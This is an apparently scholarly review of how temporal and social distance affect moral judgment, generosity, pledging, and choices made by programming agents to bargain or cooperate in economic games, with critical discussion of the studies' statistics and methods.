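The last three intervals are recalculated from the sample sizes because the published ones are too narrow. The published interval for good acts, for example, excludes zero even though the test was far from significant (p = 0.23).

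Time had no clear effect, taking the other person's viewpoint made people harsher, and thinking abstractly made them milder. The effect of time stayed near zero when Žeželj and Jokić added the earlier laboratories' data, but results varied between laboratories by more than chance would easily explain. Israeli participants were harsher about next year, American participants were harsher about tomorrow, and Serbian participants showed little difference.

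The viewpoint result supports the theory best, but it has another explanation. Participants judged the same acts either from their own viewpoint or as someone they knew would, so the distance of the person being judged didn't vary. Students who think their acquaintances are more conventional than themselves would produce the same result without thinking more abstractly.

Culture may explain part of the disagreement about temporal distance. Participants in Belgrade, on average, rated cutting up the flag slightly on the acceptable side of the scale, and a theory about the influence of moral principles predicts little about an act that doesn't break one. But culture can't explain the result of the "how" and "why" questions, which went in the same direction in Israel, the United States and Serbia.

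In a 2014 comment on the replication, Eyal and colleagues suggested that asking why leads people to look for excuses. They asked some of 83 Israeli students to think about why the people in the stories had acted as they did, asked others to think about how, and gave the rest neither instruction. Students in the "why" group reported thinking more about the circumstances and less about the broken principle than those in the "how" group. They also judged the acts somewhat more mildly, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.079).

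That is a reasonable account of an experiment in which people ask why a brother and sister slept together. It works less well for the earlier experiments, where the questions were about the participants' own health, and it doesn't explain why naming categories of animals made people milder. Eyal had tried to repeat the animal experiment and found little or no effect, so that result may not need explaining. But under the new account, abstract thinking can direct attention either to principles or to excuses, so the theory no longer predicts whether such thinking will make people stricter.

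The effect of distance also depends on whose behaviour people judge. Gong and Medin's commentary describes work by Joris Lammers in which distance in time made people harsher about others' behaviour and more lenient about their own. For example, someone might judge a driver's rudeness more harshly if it were a year away, but judge her own more leniently.

### What people want and what they think they should do

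People can also make better choices in advance without becoming stricter in their judgments. In *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) distinguish "want" options from "should" options. A want option is more rewarding than a should option in the moment but less rewarding in total afterwards. Pizza is a want option compared with salad, as is voting against a petrol tax compared with voting for it. The should option isn't always the better choice, since a large enough pleasure now can outweigh the later disadvantages.

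Economists often explain conflicts between the two by assuming that people give full weight to what happens now and a lower weight, β (beta), to everything later. Suppose an afternoon of volunteering costs 10 units of effort and brings 16 units of satisfaction in the weeks that follow. With a β of 0.5, and ignoring any further discounting, a person who decides on the day values it at

−10 + 0.5 × 16 = −2,

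and stays at home. If she decides a month ahead, both the effort and the satisfaction lie in the future, so she values it at

0.5 × (−10 + 16) = 3,

and signs up. She has the same principles on both days, and she may picture the afternoon in the same detail. Only the effort has changed weight.

In *Future lock-in*, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) report four experiments in which people were more likely to choose options they felt they should choose when those options would take effect in the distant future rather than soon. The choices concerned donations, public policy and self-improvement. In one experiment, quoted in the blog post *Beware Commitment*, people read about policies that they might feel they should support but didn't want to, including one on petrol prices. Support was greater when the policy would start in two years than when it would start as soon as possible.

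Rogers and Bazerman think construal is part of the explanation, because they also found that people leaned towards "should" options when thinking more abstractly. But the main result could arise solely because people give little weight to future costs. A voter who backs a petrol tax that starts in two years gets two years of cheap petrol first, and perhaps time to buy a smaller car.

Shoppers behave much the same way with their own money. In *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, Milkman and colleagues compared different orders placed by the same customers of an online grocer. The longer the gap between order and delivery, the less people spent and the greater the share of "should" items, such as vegetables. Customers chose the gap themselves, though, so the orders may have had different purposes, such as a party tomorrow or restocking the fridge next week.

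Eating vegetables mainly benefits the eater, whereas a donation benefits someone else and counts as a "should" option under this definition only if the donor later feels better for having made it. Evidence that people plan to eat well is therefore only indirect evidence that they plan to be generous.

### Friends, strangers and observers

The dictator game is a simple test of generosity. One player, the dictator, divides a sum of money between themselves and a recipient. The recipient cannot refuse the split, so the dictator has no strategic reason to give.

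In a 1996 paper, the economists Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith used this game to study what they called social distance. In their most anonymous procedure, dictators took money from envelopes in private, and some envelopes contained only blank slips of paper, so not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. About two thirds gave nothing, compared with about a fifth under the usual procedure. Giving rose as the researchers made the procedure less anonymous.

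But the recipient was a stranger throughout. The researchers varied the dictator's distance from an observer, not from the recipient. Their results show that people are less generous when nobody will know, not that they care less about someone remote.

Experiments with friends test the effect of closeness to the recipient more directly. Stephen Leider and colleagues (2009) had university students divide money with people at different distances in their social network. Students gave 52% more to friends than to random strangers, even when the recipient would not learn who gave it. They gave friends still more when the friend would find out, if giving increased the total amount to be shared. The first increase seems to come from affection, and the second from expecting something in return.

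In 2006, the psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin measured how quickly generosity falls with distance. They asked people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from the dearest to a mere acquaintance, and to choose between money for themselves and $75 for someone on the list. The sums people would give up followed the same kind of curve as the value of delayed rewards:

v = V / (1 + kN),

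where N is the person's place on the list, V is the sum one would give up for somebody at no distance at all, and k is how steeply generosity declines. If V is $75 and k is 0.05, a person would give up about $71 for the first name on the list, $50 for the tenth and $12.50 for the hundredth. All the money was imaginary, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the sums.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer also risks a refusal. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick (1995) compared the effects of hiding players' choices from the experimenter and removing the responder's power to punish. Secrecy changed people's play little, but proposers became much more selfish when a refusal could no longer cost them anything. Secrecy therefore seems to matter less when the other player can punish the proposer.

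Social distance can also make people less willing to punish unfairness. Hyunji Kim, Simone Schnall and colleagues (2013) had responders play either for themselves or on behalf of someone else. Responders rejected fewer unfair offers when playing for a stranger than when playing for themselves or someone close. By the convention that counts rejecting lopsided offers as fair behaviour, distance made them less fair, since they let greedy proposers keep the money. Their choices could also be called kinder, because the stranger receives something.

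### The future self as another person

People may also feel distant from themselves. Emily Pronin, Christopher Olivola and Kathleen Kennedy (2008) found that people treat their future selves somewhat as they treat others. According to Big Think's *finding your future self*, people in the study often avoided a helpful but unpleasant task when they had to do it immediately. Students asked to tutor their peers offered 27 minutes on average for that term and 85 minutes for the following term. They decided that other students should give 120 minutes on average.

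The students may have been generous with next term's time because it didn't quite feel like their own, rather than because thinking about next term made them more principled. Distance can therefore reduce giving when the giver feels remote from the person being helped, and increase it when she feels remote from the person who has to give something up, including herself in six months.

This also explains the blood donor more simply. She can agree to a distant appointment because she doesn't yet identify with the person who will give the blood. But a student might also make a larger offer for next term because she wrongly expects to be less busy then. The figure for other students is harder to explain that way, unless people think everyone else has more free time.

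### Giving now and giving later

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) studied delay with real money in *Time inconsistent charitable giving*. They invited students in California to two sessions exactly a week apart. In the first session, they asked each student to give $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. For 179 students, the money would come out of that day's payment. For the other 173, it would come out of the next week's payment, and they couldn't change their minds. In the first group, 31% gave, compared with 45% in the second (d ≈ 0.33).

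The recipients were equally remote in both groups, so the difference comes from the timing. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia explain it by when donors enjoy the credit for giving, in their own eyes or in other people's. A donor gets some of this credit as soon as she says yes, even if the money leaves her pocket later. A simplified version of their model makes the value of giving now

v + m − c,

where c is the cost of the gift, v is the satisfaction when the charity gets the money, and m is the credit for saying yes. If she pays next week, the value becomes

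δ(v − c) + m(1 + δb),

where δ (delta) is the weight on next week and b is how much of the credit she enjoys again when she pays. Suppose the gift costs $5, the satisfaction is worth $3 to her and the credit $1.90. Giving now is worth −$0.10, so she refuses. With a δ of 0.99 and a b of 0.1, giving next week is worth about +$0.11, so she agrees. She doesn't have to be impatient, because enjoying a little of the credit twice is enough.

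A second experiment asked 163 students the same question twice, a week ahead and again on the day. All gifts would be paid in the second week, and a random draw decided which answer counted. About 23% said yes in advance and no on the day, while 14% did the reverse. The difference was borderline significant, and became clearer when the researchers added a repeat of the experiment.

In the first week, the students could also choose a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that their early answer would be the one that counted. Of those who said yes in advance and no on the day, about two thirds had picked 10%. Many of them seem to have wanted to say yes without being held to it.

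In a third experiment, the researchers announced some of the answers to the 20 or so other people in the room. The gap between early and late generosity was 10 percentage points without announcements and more than doubled with them. The increase was clearest when the audience heard the early answer and how binding it was, but would never hear the late one. Because the audience made a difference, bringing principles to mind is probably not the only way distance affects generosity.

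Revocable promises raised far less money than binding ones. In *The Pledging Puzzle* (2021), Andreoni and Serra-Garcia let students pledge $5 and asked them to confirm it a week later. At first, 65.5% pledged, about twice the 31% who gave when they had to pay at once. But 46.9% of the pledgers who received no thank-you note then backed out, so only about 35% of the group gave in the end. The difference between 35% and 31% could easily be chance. The comparison group was the same 179 students as in the first experiment, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence about how many people give on the spot.

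Other students could choose between giving at once and pledging. Of the pledgers who weren't thanked, 70.8% backed out, presumably because the keenest donors had given at once. A thank-you email sent on the day of the pledge cut this to 47.9%. Those who got the email also reported feeling more pressure to donate, so the email seems to have worked at least partly by making it more awkward to back out.

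Delay doesn't always make people more generous, even when they can't back out. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia cite two studies of the dictator game, by Kovarik and by Dreber and colleagues, in which dictators kept more for themselves when the payments would come later. In another study, by Kölle and Wenner, people divided unpleasant work instead of money, and delay made them more generous. The results may conflict because delay makes both the giver's loss and the recipient's gain seem smaller, and which one shrinks more may depend on what people are dividing.

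### A pledge to a stranger

Suppose a woman is asked today for £20 to help someone whose flat has burned down. She can pay now, or sign a pledge and pay next month. In this example, with invented figures, she values a pound that reaches a friend as much as 90p for herself, and a pound that reaches a stranger as much as 60p. She gets credit or pride worth £6 to her as soon as she says yes. If the payment is a month away, her loss and the recipient's gain both feel 70% as large as they would today.

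| Recipient and payment date | Recipient's gain, as she values it | Her cost | Credit for saying yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, today | 18.0 | −20 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Stranger, today | 12.0 | −20 | 6 | −2.0 |
| Friend, next month | 12.6 | −14 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Stranger, next month | 8.4 | −14 | 6 | 0.4 |

She would help a friend whether she had to pay today or could pledge to pay later. She refuses to pay the stranger today because the social distance between them lowers the value of the gift by £6. Delaying the payment raises the value by £2.40, which is just enough for her to sign the pledge.

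Small changes in these numbers would make her refuse to pledge. If she cared a little less about the stranger, and valued each pound he received at 50p, the total for next month would be −£1. She would also refuse if delay shrank his gain to 60% but her cost only to 70%. That may be what happened with the dictators who kept more when payment was delayed.

Without the £6, paying the stranger would be worth −£8 to her today and −£5.60 next month, so delay would shrink the loss but not turn it into a gain. The £6 could come from the pleasure of acting on a principle or from looking good to whoever is asking, and we can't tell which from her signature on the pledge. One way to find out would be to let her pledge in secret.

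By the time the payment falls due, she has already enjoyed the credit. The stranger's gain is worth £12 to her and the cost is £20 again, so she will back out unless breaking her word feels at least as bad as losing £8. If the pledge is binding, she gives the stranger £20, even though she would have refused on either day if he had asked for immediate payment.

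## Programming an agent to bargain

Someone who programs an agent to bargain commits herself in advance, as she would by signing a binding pledge. But she also has to write her choice as an instruction, and the agent deals with the counterpart in her place. Early studies had conflicting results on how this changes people's choices. In later experiments, de Melo and colleagues found that people who bargained through an agent made larger offers and rejected small offers more often than people who bargained directly.

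### Agents written by students

Computer scientists first had students write agents because testing an online market on hundreds of volunteers is slow and expensive, while agents can play thousands of rounds for almost nothing. Agents can stand in for volunteers only if they behave like people, so researchers began comparing the two.

*The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) used a trading game called Colored Trails. Four players each try to move a piece across a board of coloured squares to a goal, and to enter a square, a player has to hand in a chip of the same colour. Most players lack a chip they need, so they have to trade, but they can break their promises. In one group, 208 computer science students played the game themselves. Other students from the same university wrote agents to play it, and 11 of the agents worked well enough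 to use.

People and agents differed most clearly when they started with every chip they needed. In this position, 11% of people took no part in any exchange, compared with 81% of agents. Being unhelpful didn't earn the agents more points. In games where everyone needed help, people averaged 161 points and agents averaged 95.

De Melo and colleagues describe these agents as more demanding than people. Grosz and colleagues describe them as closer to game theory, which predicts that nobody trades in this game. The agents may instead have been less helpful because an agent helps only if its author thought of programming it to, while a person can say yes to a request without having planned to. The researchers also had each agent play with three copies of itself, so an unhelpful agent always had unhelpful partners. With only 11 agents, they left open whether the result would hold for other groups.

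Elmalech and Sarne (2013), in *Evaluating the Applicability of Peer-Designed Agents for Mechanism Evaluation*, compared 31 agents with 150 people in a shopping task where it costs money to check each seller's price. The best strategy is to set a threshold and stop at the first price below it. Suppose each price is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100, and each check costs £2. If the lowest price so far is r, the next one has a chance of r/100 of being lower, and it is then lower by r/2 on average. Another check therefore saves

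(r / 100) × (r / 2) = r² / 200.

This equals the £2 cost when r is £20, so the shopper should keep looking until she finds a price below £20. The agents' decisions were more than twice as close to the best strategy as people's. De Melo and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people program agents to behave more as game theory predicts. But it is poor evidence about fairness, because the shopper has nobody to treat fairly or unfairly.

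Writing an agent can also change how its author plays. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon (2014), in *Can Agent Development Affect Developer’s Strategy?*, used a game in which players earn money by clicking on one of three doors. Switching doors costs a click, and doors that players neglect shrink and eventually vanish. Most people waste clicks keeping all three open. Of 31 students who simply played, 32% avoided switching in the half of the game that counted, compared with 65% of 48 students who had first written an agent. In a separate experiment with 100 online workers, those who described their strategy in words before playing did no better than those who didn't. Most of these workers weren't programmers, so the two experiments differed in more than the task. Still, the second result is a reason for caution about the later bargaining experiments, in which people "programmed" their agents by filling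 out a form.

Chalamish, Sarne and Kraus (2008), in *Programming Agents as a Means of Capturing Self-Strategy*, found that people could generally write agents that reproduced their own strategies, although some wrote agents that behaved differently from themselves. Participants played blackjack, a shopping game, a betting game and a parking game at least 20 times each, then wrote agents for all four. The researchers put each agent in the same situations that its author had faced. But they had told one group to make agents that copied their own play as closely as possible. People may be able to do this and still prefer, when free to choose, an agent that behaves better or worse than they do.

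*Peer-Design Agents for Reliably Evaluating Distribution of Outcomes in Environments Involving People* (Mash, Lin and Sarne, 2014) compared 132 agents with more than 700 people and found that the agents reproduced the spread of people's choices when the agents' programmers resembled those people. *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators using Peer Designed Agents* (Lin, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) tested automated negotiators on more than 300 people and on 50 agents written by students. De Melo and colleagues count the 2010 study among those that found no difference. However, Elmalech and Sarne point out that a system can perform equally well with agents and with people even when the agents decide differently from the people.

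The early results conflict partly because the researchers were studying different things. Some asked whether people can describe their own behaviour, and others asked whether programming improves reasoning. Few of the tasks forced participants to choose between their own interests and someone else's.

### Larger offers

De Melo and colleagues used simpler games and randomly assigned people to play directly or through an agent, which they set up using a form that required no programming skills. In the first experiment, 197 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, divided 20 lottery tickets in the ultimatum and impunity games. Those with an agent entered their offers in the form before the game started, and the agent made the offers for them.

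People offered 7.22 tickets on average through an agent and 6.39 directly. The difference has a d of about 0.29 and a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 1.6 tickets. If the true effect is this large, another experiment of the same size would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

An earlier conference paper, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch's *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), reports an experiment with 194 people in which offers averaged 7.09 tickets when made through an agent and 6.33 when made directly. The two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment, because the design, averages and participants' ages are so similar. We should therefore count it only once.

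In the conference paper, the effect of using an agent did not clearly differ between the two games, which makes it less likely that people with agents were just guarding against a refusal. The researchers also measured how cooperative each participant generally was. Cooperative people offered 8.01 tickets and the rest 5.41, a much larger difference than the one between using an agent and playing directly.

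In 2016, de Melo and colleagues suggested that people were protecting their reputations, since an agent may represent its owner's values to many counterparts. In 2018, de Melo and colleagues set this explanation aside because participants were anonymous and would meet each counterpart only once. They argued instead that writing a rule makes people think through every situation.

That explanation doesn't suit this experiment well, because a proposer had to choose only a single number whether she used an agent or not.

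### More refusals

If people with agents care more about fairness, they should also refuse unfair offers more often. De Melo and colleagues predicted this in their 2016 paper, before publishing any results from responders, and tested it in the second experiment of their 2018 paper. All 198 participants received offers of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. People playing directly saw the offer and then accepted or refused it. People using an agent filled out a form beforehand, marking whether the agent should accept each possible offer from 0 to 20. Those using an agent accepted the low offers 39% of the time, compared with 62% for those playing directly.

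De Melo and colleagues ran a third experiment with 300 people and added a group that used the strategy method, to separate the effect of the agent from that of deciding in advance. *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2017) reports a similar experiment with 145 people, some of whom gave their instructions to another participant instead of a machine. The person who gave the instructions kept all the tickets in either case.

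The table shows how often people accepted the low offers, averaged over the two games.

| Experiment | People | Directly | Through a machine agent | In advance, without a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2018 | 198 | 62% | 39% | |
| Third, 2018 | 300 | 60% | 45% | 46% (strategy method) |
| 2017 | 145 | 53% | 37% | 38% (instructed person) |

The three differences between direct play and machine agents correspond to d values of about 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. On average, with more weight given to the more precise estimates, people accepted low offers about 18 percentage points less often through an agent. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 12 to 25 points, so this result is much firmer than the one for proposers.

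The machine itself seems to matter little, since people gave almost the same answers whether they were instructing a machine, instructing a person or deciding early. But these comparisons are not very precise. In the third experiment, results for the agent and the strategy method differed by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so a machine could still have a modest effect of its own.

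Research on the strategy method gives some independent support. De Melo and colleagues cite a 2004 meta-analysis of ultimatum games by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, which found that proposers offered more, and responders refused unfair offers more often, when experimenters used the strategy method.

People who filled out the form decided early, but they also saw the low offers alongside 19 others, including an even split. Two or three tickets may look worse next to ten than they do alone. To separate the effects of timing and comparison, researchers could ask some people to decide early about a single offer.

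### A negotiation over phones

In the fourth experiment, de Melo and colleagues had 96 people negotiate the sale of a batch of mobile phones. They had to agree with a buyer on the price, the warranty and the length of the financing contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the seller, and the researchers converted points into lottery tickets. Sellers who reached no agreement got no tickets.

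The buyer was a script that conceded very little. Its first offer was worth 30 points to the seller, and its sixth and last was worth 140. Participants who negotiated directly responded to each offer as it came. The other participants trained an agent by responding to 21 sample offers, three for each of seven stages of the negotiation. The researchers told them the agent would use machine learning to work out what to do in other situations.

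Only 23% of people using agents reached an agreement, compared with 44% of those negotiating directly. That is a difference of about ten people. The two groups also differed in what they asked for:

| | Directly | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final demand | 307 points | 484 points |
| Reduction from first demand to last | 266 points | 80 points |

Adding the two rows shows that the groups opened with almost the same demands, about 573 points for people negotiating directly and 564 for people using agents. Programming an agent therefore made people concede less, rather than open with tougher demands. Someone negotiating directly faces one poor offer after another and may start to worry about ending up with nothing, while someone training an agent gives all her answers before the buyer has refused anything.

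The sample offers may also have affected the result. A third of them matched the buyer's real offers, but the others were better, and the best was worth 470 points. People who saw the samples may have expected more from the buyer than people who saw only the real offers. It would have been fairer to show both groups the same samples.

Holding out lowered earnings. Even if everyone who agreed had waited for the buyer's best offer, people using agents would have earned only about 32 points on average (23% of 140), compared with about 62 for people negotiating directly. Toughness could have earned more against a real buyer, who might have made concessions.

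### Whether agents made people feel more distant

In the second experiment, de Melo and colleagues also gave responders their eight-item questionnaire about the counterpart, with answers from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The average answer was 3.20 among people using an agent and 2.70 among people playing directly. The researchers concluded that programming an agent had made the counterpart feel more distant. Because programming an agent also made people refuse more unfair offers, they argued that it must increase concern for fairness through a separate mechanism, despite the added distance.

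A high average score may indicate closeness rather than distance. Seven of the eight questions are about closeness, such as how likely the counterpart would be to become a close friend. Only one is about distance, namely how much the counterpart would be a stranger. The average measures distance only if the researchers reversed the answers to the seven closeness questions first, and they don't mention doing so.

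The scores are easier to believe if the researchers didn't reverse the answers. In that case, everyone felt fairly distant, and people using agents felt slightly closer to their counterparts than people playing directly did. If the researchers did reverse the answers, a distance score of 2.70 is equivalent to a closeness score of 5.30 out of 7, which would mean that people playing directly felt rather close to an anonymous person who offered them 2 or 3 tickets out of 20.

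So we can't safely conclude that people became fairer despite feeling more distant, or that feeling closer made them fairer. People who had to answer a stingy offer in person may have liked their counterpart less afterwards.

### Fair or merely tough

De Melo and colleagues follow the convention of counting both larger offers and more refusals as fair, but the two affect the counterpart very differently. A proposer who raises her offer from 6 tickets to 7 gives the responder one more ticket, whereas a responder who refuses 3 tickets in the ultimatum game takes 17 away from the proposer.

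De Melo and colleagues defend the convention in the 2017 paper by pointing out that people dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to punish unfairness. They expect agents to make society better off in the long run because fewer offers would be refused. This could happen if proposers learned that low offers fail and began to offer more. In the impunity game, however, refusals make the outcome less equal and give proposers no reason to offer more.

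People in the 2017 experiment clearly distinguished between the games, accepting 65% of the low offers in the impunity game and only 19% in the ultimatum game. De Melo and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of instructing someone else differed between the games, which suggests that the effect was not due only to a wish to hurt the proposer. People may also refuse offers in the impunity game out of pride, or because they have set a minimum they will accept.

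Fairness is even harder to tell from toughness in the negotiation, because the sellers didn't know what each deal was worth to the buyer and so couldn't know which deals were fair. De Melo and colleagues also interpret tough bargaining inconsistently. In setting out their hypotheses, they cite the demanding agents in Colored Trails as a sign that programming makes people less fair, but when their own participants made agents more demanding, they took it as a sign of greater fairness because the buyer was being unfair.

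Results from a trust game are also mixed. Azaria, Richardson and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Agents’ Behavior in the Trust-Revenge Game in Comparison to Other Cultures*, studied agents in a game where players can trust each other and take revenge. According to de Melo and colleagues, people in a later version of this research were as trusting through agents as in direct play, but slightly more vengeful. Agents played only against agents, and people only against people, so the extra revenge may have been a response to the type of opponent.

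Researchers could separate concern for equality from toughness by having the counterpart make a generous offer. If a proposer gave away 14 of 20 tickets, someone who cared about equality might hesitate to accept, while someone who was merely tough would take them. In a negotiation with known payoffs, a fair-minded person would tell her agent to settle for an even split, while a tough one would tell it to push for more.

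The larger offers in the first experiment are the best evidence so far of greater fairness, because those proposers gave something up, but this result also has the weakest statistical support.

### Scripts, suspicion and small stakes

The scripted counterparts limited what the experiments could show. Responders who played directly never received a middling offer, such as 6 or 7 tickets, so we don't know whether the agents would have been stricter about those too. The scripts also couldn't learn, so no proposer in these experiments could respond to refusals, as the argument that agents will make society fairer requires.

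Deception is a bigger concern. To make the human counterparts believable, de Melo and colleagues had participants wait 30 to 45 seconds while a fictitious server supposedly matched them with other people. In the 2016 and 2017 papers, they checked whether participants remembered which condition they were in, but not whether they believed the counterpart was real. Someone who suspects that the counterpart is fake has little reason to make a generous offer or to punish a mean one. If people playing directly were more suspicious than people using agents, they would have offered less and accepted more, which is what happened. There is no evidence that they were more suspicious, but the researchers could easily have asked them.

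The stakes were also low. If all 197 proposers in the first experiment were competing for a single $30 prize in the impunity game, each ticket was worth about a cent, and the extra generosity of people using agents cost them even less. Participants may have thought of the tickets as a chance at $30 rather than as a cent each, but even $30 is far less than what is at stake when someone sells a house through an agent.

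The same three researchers ran all of these bargaining experiments, recruiting American workers from the same website. They found the responder result three times, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But any flaw in the procedure, such as the fictitious server, could have affected all three experiments in the same way.

### Bargaining with someone else's agent

The first experiment also varied who received the offer. Some proposers believed they were dealing with another participant, and others with an agent acting for another participant. They offered 7.27 tickets to people and 6.34 to agents, even though a person would supposedly get the tickets either way. De Melo and colleagues attribute this to greater psychological distance from the person behind the agent. But they didn't measure distance in that experiment, and when they measured it among responders, the responders rated human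 and agent counterparts as almost equally distant.

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports a larger, independent test with 1,198 people. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between a division of money that favoured themselves and one that favoured their partner. The partner was either a person or a machine, and the researchers varied what happened to the machine's earnings.

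| Partner | Who got the partner's earnings | How often people shared |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants weren't told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine kept them | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Putting a machine between giver and receiver reduced sharing by about a fifth. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, it reduced offers by about an eighth. The reduction was much larger when no person would benefit, so people responded mainly to who would benefit.

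Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much of their own money people would give up to increase their partner's earnings by £1. People who were earning more than their partner would give up about 53p for a person, about 31p for a machine with a person behind it, and almost nothing for a machine without one. People who were earning less treated people and machines alike. This may explain why responders in the bargaining experiments, who were getting the worse deal, were as annoyed by a low offer from an agent as by one from a person, and about as likely to accept it.

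People may also persuade themselves that a machine isn't acting for anyone. Among decision-makers who weren't told where the machine's earnings went, 42% said afterwards that nobody got the money, compared with 18% of people who read the same instructions but had no money at stake. An agent's owner might therefore get better offers if the agent reminded the other side that it was acting for somebody.

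The two effects on offers can offset each other. If we assume that they simply add up, the averages from the first experiment imply the following offers, in tickets out of 20:

| | Offer to a person | Offer to another person's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Made directly | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Made through an agent | 7.7 | 6.8 |

People receive the largest offers when they bargain in person with someone else's agent, and the smallest when their own agent bargains with someone who is there in person. When both sides use agents, the average offer is almost the same as when neither does.

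## Programming agents for social dilemmas

When people bargain through an agent, it is hard to tell whether a tough instruction comes from fairness or a wish to get more. Cooperation in a social dilemma is easier to interpret, because the person gives something up and the group does better. Researchers have mainly used two such dilemmas to study how people program agents. In one, drivers choose between their own comfort and the environment. In the other, a group has to raise enough money to avoid a likely loss.

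### Five experiments with self-driving cars

In 2019, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch published five computer experiments with 1,225 volunteers. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans each played with three other people. Their imaginary cars stopped, and they had to decide whether to turn on the air conditioning, which would make them more comfortable but use more energy. Half decided in the moment, as if they were driving, and the others programmed a self-driving car in advance. The situation came up ten times, and the players chose simultaneously without communicating.

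This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. Suppose, with invented figures, that turning on the air conditioning gives a driver 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the four players, including that driver. She gains 2 points by turning it on, whatever the others do. But if all four turn it on, each ends up with 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than the zero each would get if all four left it off.

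People who programmed their cars left the air conditioning off more often than people who drove. Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, summarises what each experiment added:

| Experiment | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programming against direct choice | Programmers cooperated more, whatever their social values |
| 2 | Why programming has this effect | Short-term rewards mattered less to programmers |
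| 3 | Reprogramming during play | Programmers still cooperated more |
| 4 | Cooperative or competitive counterparts | People adjusted their programs to how others had behaved |
| 5 | An abstract dilemma without cars | Programmers still cooperated more |

With about 48 people in each group, a simple comparison in the first experiment would find a statistically significant difference only if d were about 0.4 or more. As with other small experiments, the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. But the follow-up experiments had more participants and gave the same result, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

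In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies press release *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch says the team had expected people to be more selfish when acting through a machine, because earlier research on human intermediaries suggested this. For example, the economists Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that people who could appoint someone to share out money for them tended to pick whoever gave away the least. Researchers who expect one result are less likely to steer an experiment towards another. However, Gratch's team had already reported in 2016 that people made larger offers through agents.

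### Less tempting rewards

De Melo and colleagues explain the effect by salience, which is how strongly something stands out in a person's mind. They think programming makes selfish short-term rewards less salient, so people give more weight to broader goals.

We can add this to the invented payoffs. Turning on the air conditioning gains the driver 2 points and costs the other three players 3 points in total. Let s be how strongly she feels her own gain, and w how much she cares about a point lost by someone else. She leaves it off if

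2s < 3w.

Suppose w is 0.5 whether she drives or programs the car, so she cares about the others equally in both cases and the harm to them counts as 1.5. If s is 1 when she drives, her gain counts as 2 and she turns it on. If s falls to 0.7 when she programs the car, her gain counts as 1.4 and she leaves it off.

In this example, programming changes choices only for people with a w between about 0.47 and 0.67. More selfish people turn the air conditioning on either way, and more generous people leave it off either way. So a test that looks for the effect of programming to rise or fall steadily with generosity could miss a real influence of social values. The first experiment was also too small to rule out sizeable differences in the effect between selfish and generous people. Detecting a difference between two groups' effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect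 itself, if the difference is as large as the effect.

The second experiment supports the salience account, but this kind of evidence has a common weakness. Researchers can't observe salience directly, so they rely on people's reports or indirect signs. They then typically use a mediation analysis to separate the part of the effect that runs through salience from the rest. As in the earlier calculation for abstraction, that part is a × b, where a is now how much programming changes salience, and b is how much cooperation changes with salience among people who used the same method. Suppose programming lowers the salience of short-term rewards by 0.5 standard deviations, and cooperation is 0.4 standard deviations higher for every standard deviation that salience is lower. The part that runs through salience is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the total effect is 0.4, salience appears to account for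 half of it.

Random assignment to programming or driving lets us interpret a as a causal effect, but not b. People who left the air conditioning off may decide afterwards that comfort never mattered much to them. Or careful people may both pay less attention to short-term rewards and cooperate more, without the first causing the second. A mediation analysis can therefore show that the results are consistent with the salience account, but not that lower salience caused the cooperation. For stronger evidence, researchers could vary salience directly, for example by showing some players each round's points in large figures and others only the group's total.

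It is also unclear which reward tempted participants. Pacific Standard suggests that a driver waiting at a light turns on the air conditioning almost by reflex because she is uncomfortable. But the participants were sitting at computers, and their decisions didn't cool them. The effect also appeared in the abstract version, so it doesn't depend on imagining a hot car. If salience causes the effect, it must do so even with ordinary game payoffs.

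### Changing the program

If people who program their cars cooperate more than drivers only because they can't change their instructions, the difference should disappear once they can reprogram the cars during play. The difference persisted in the third experiment, which makes this explanation less likely, although people may be slow to change a program even when they can.

In the fourth experiment, people adjusted their programs after seeing how their counterparts behaved. According to Pacific Standard, programming had its effect whether others were cooperative or competitive. These findings are compatible because selfish counterparts can make both programmers and drivers less cooperative without eliminating the difference between them.

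A Chinese study, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, also found that people cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car in advance than when they chose directly. In another part of the study, participants could change decisions the system made automatically, and their final choices were more cooperative the more cooperative those initial decisions were. Perhaps the first program has a similar influence in the experiments by de Melo and colleagues. Someone who writes a cooperative program before play starts would then need a reason to change it, while a driver has to choose again every time.

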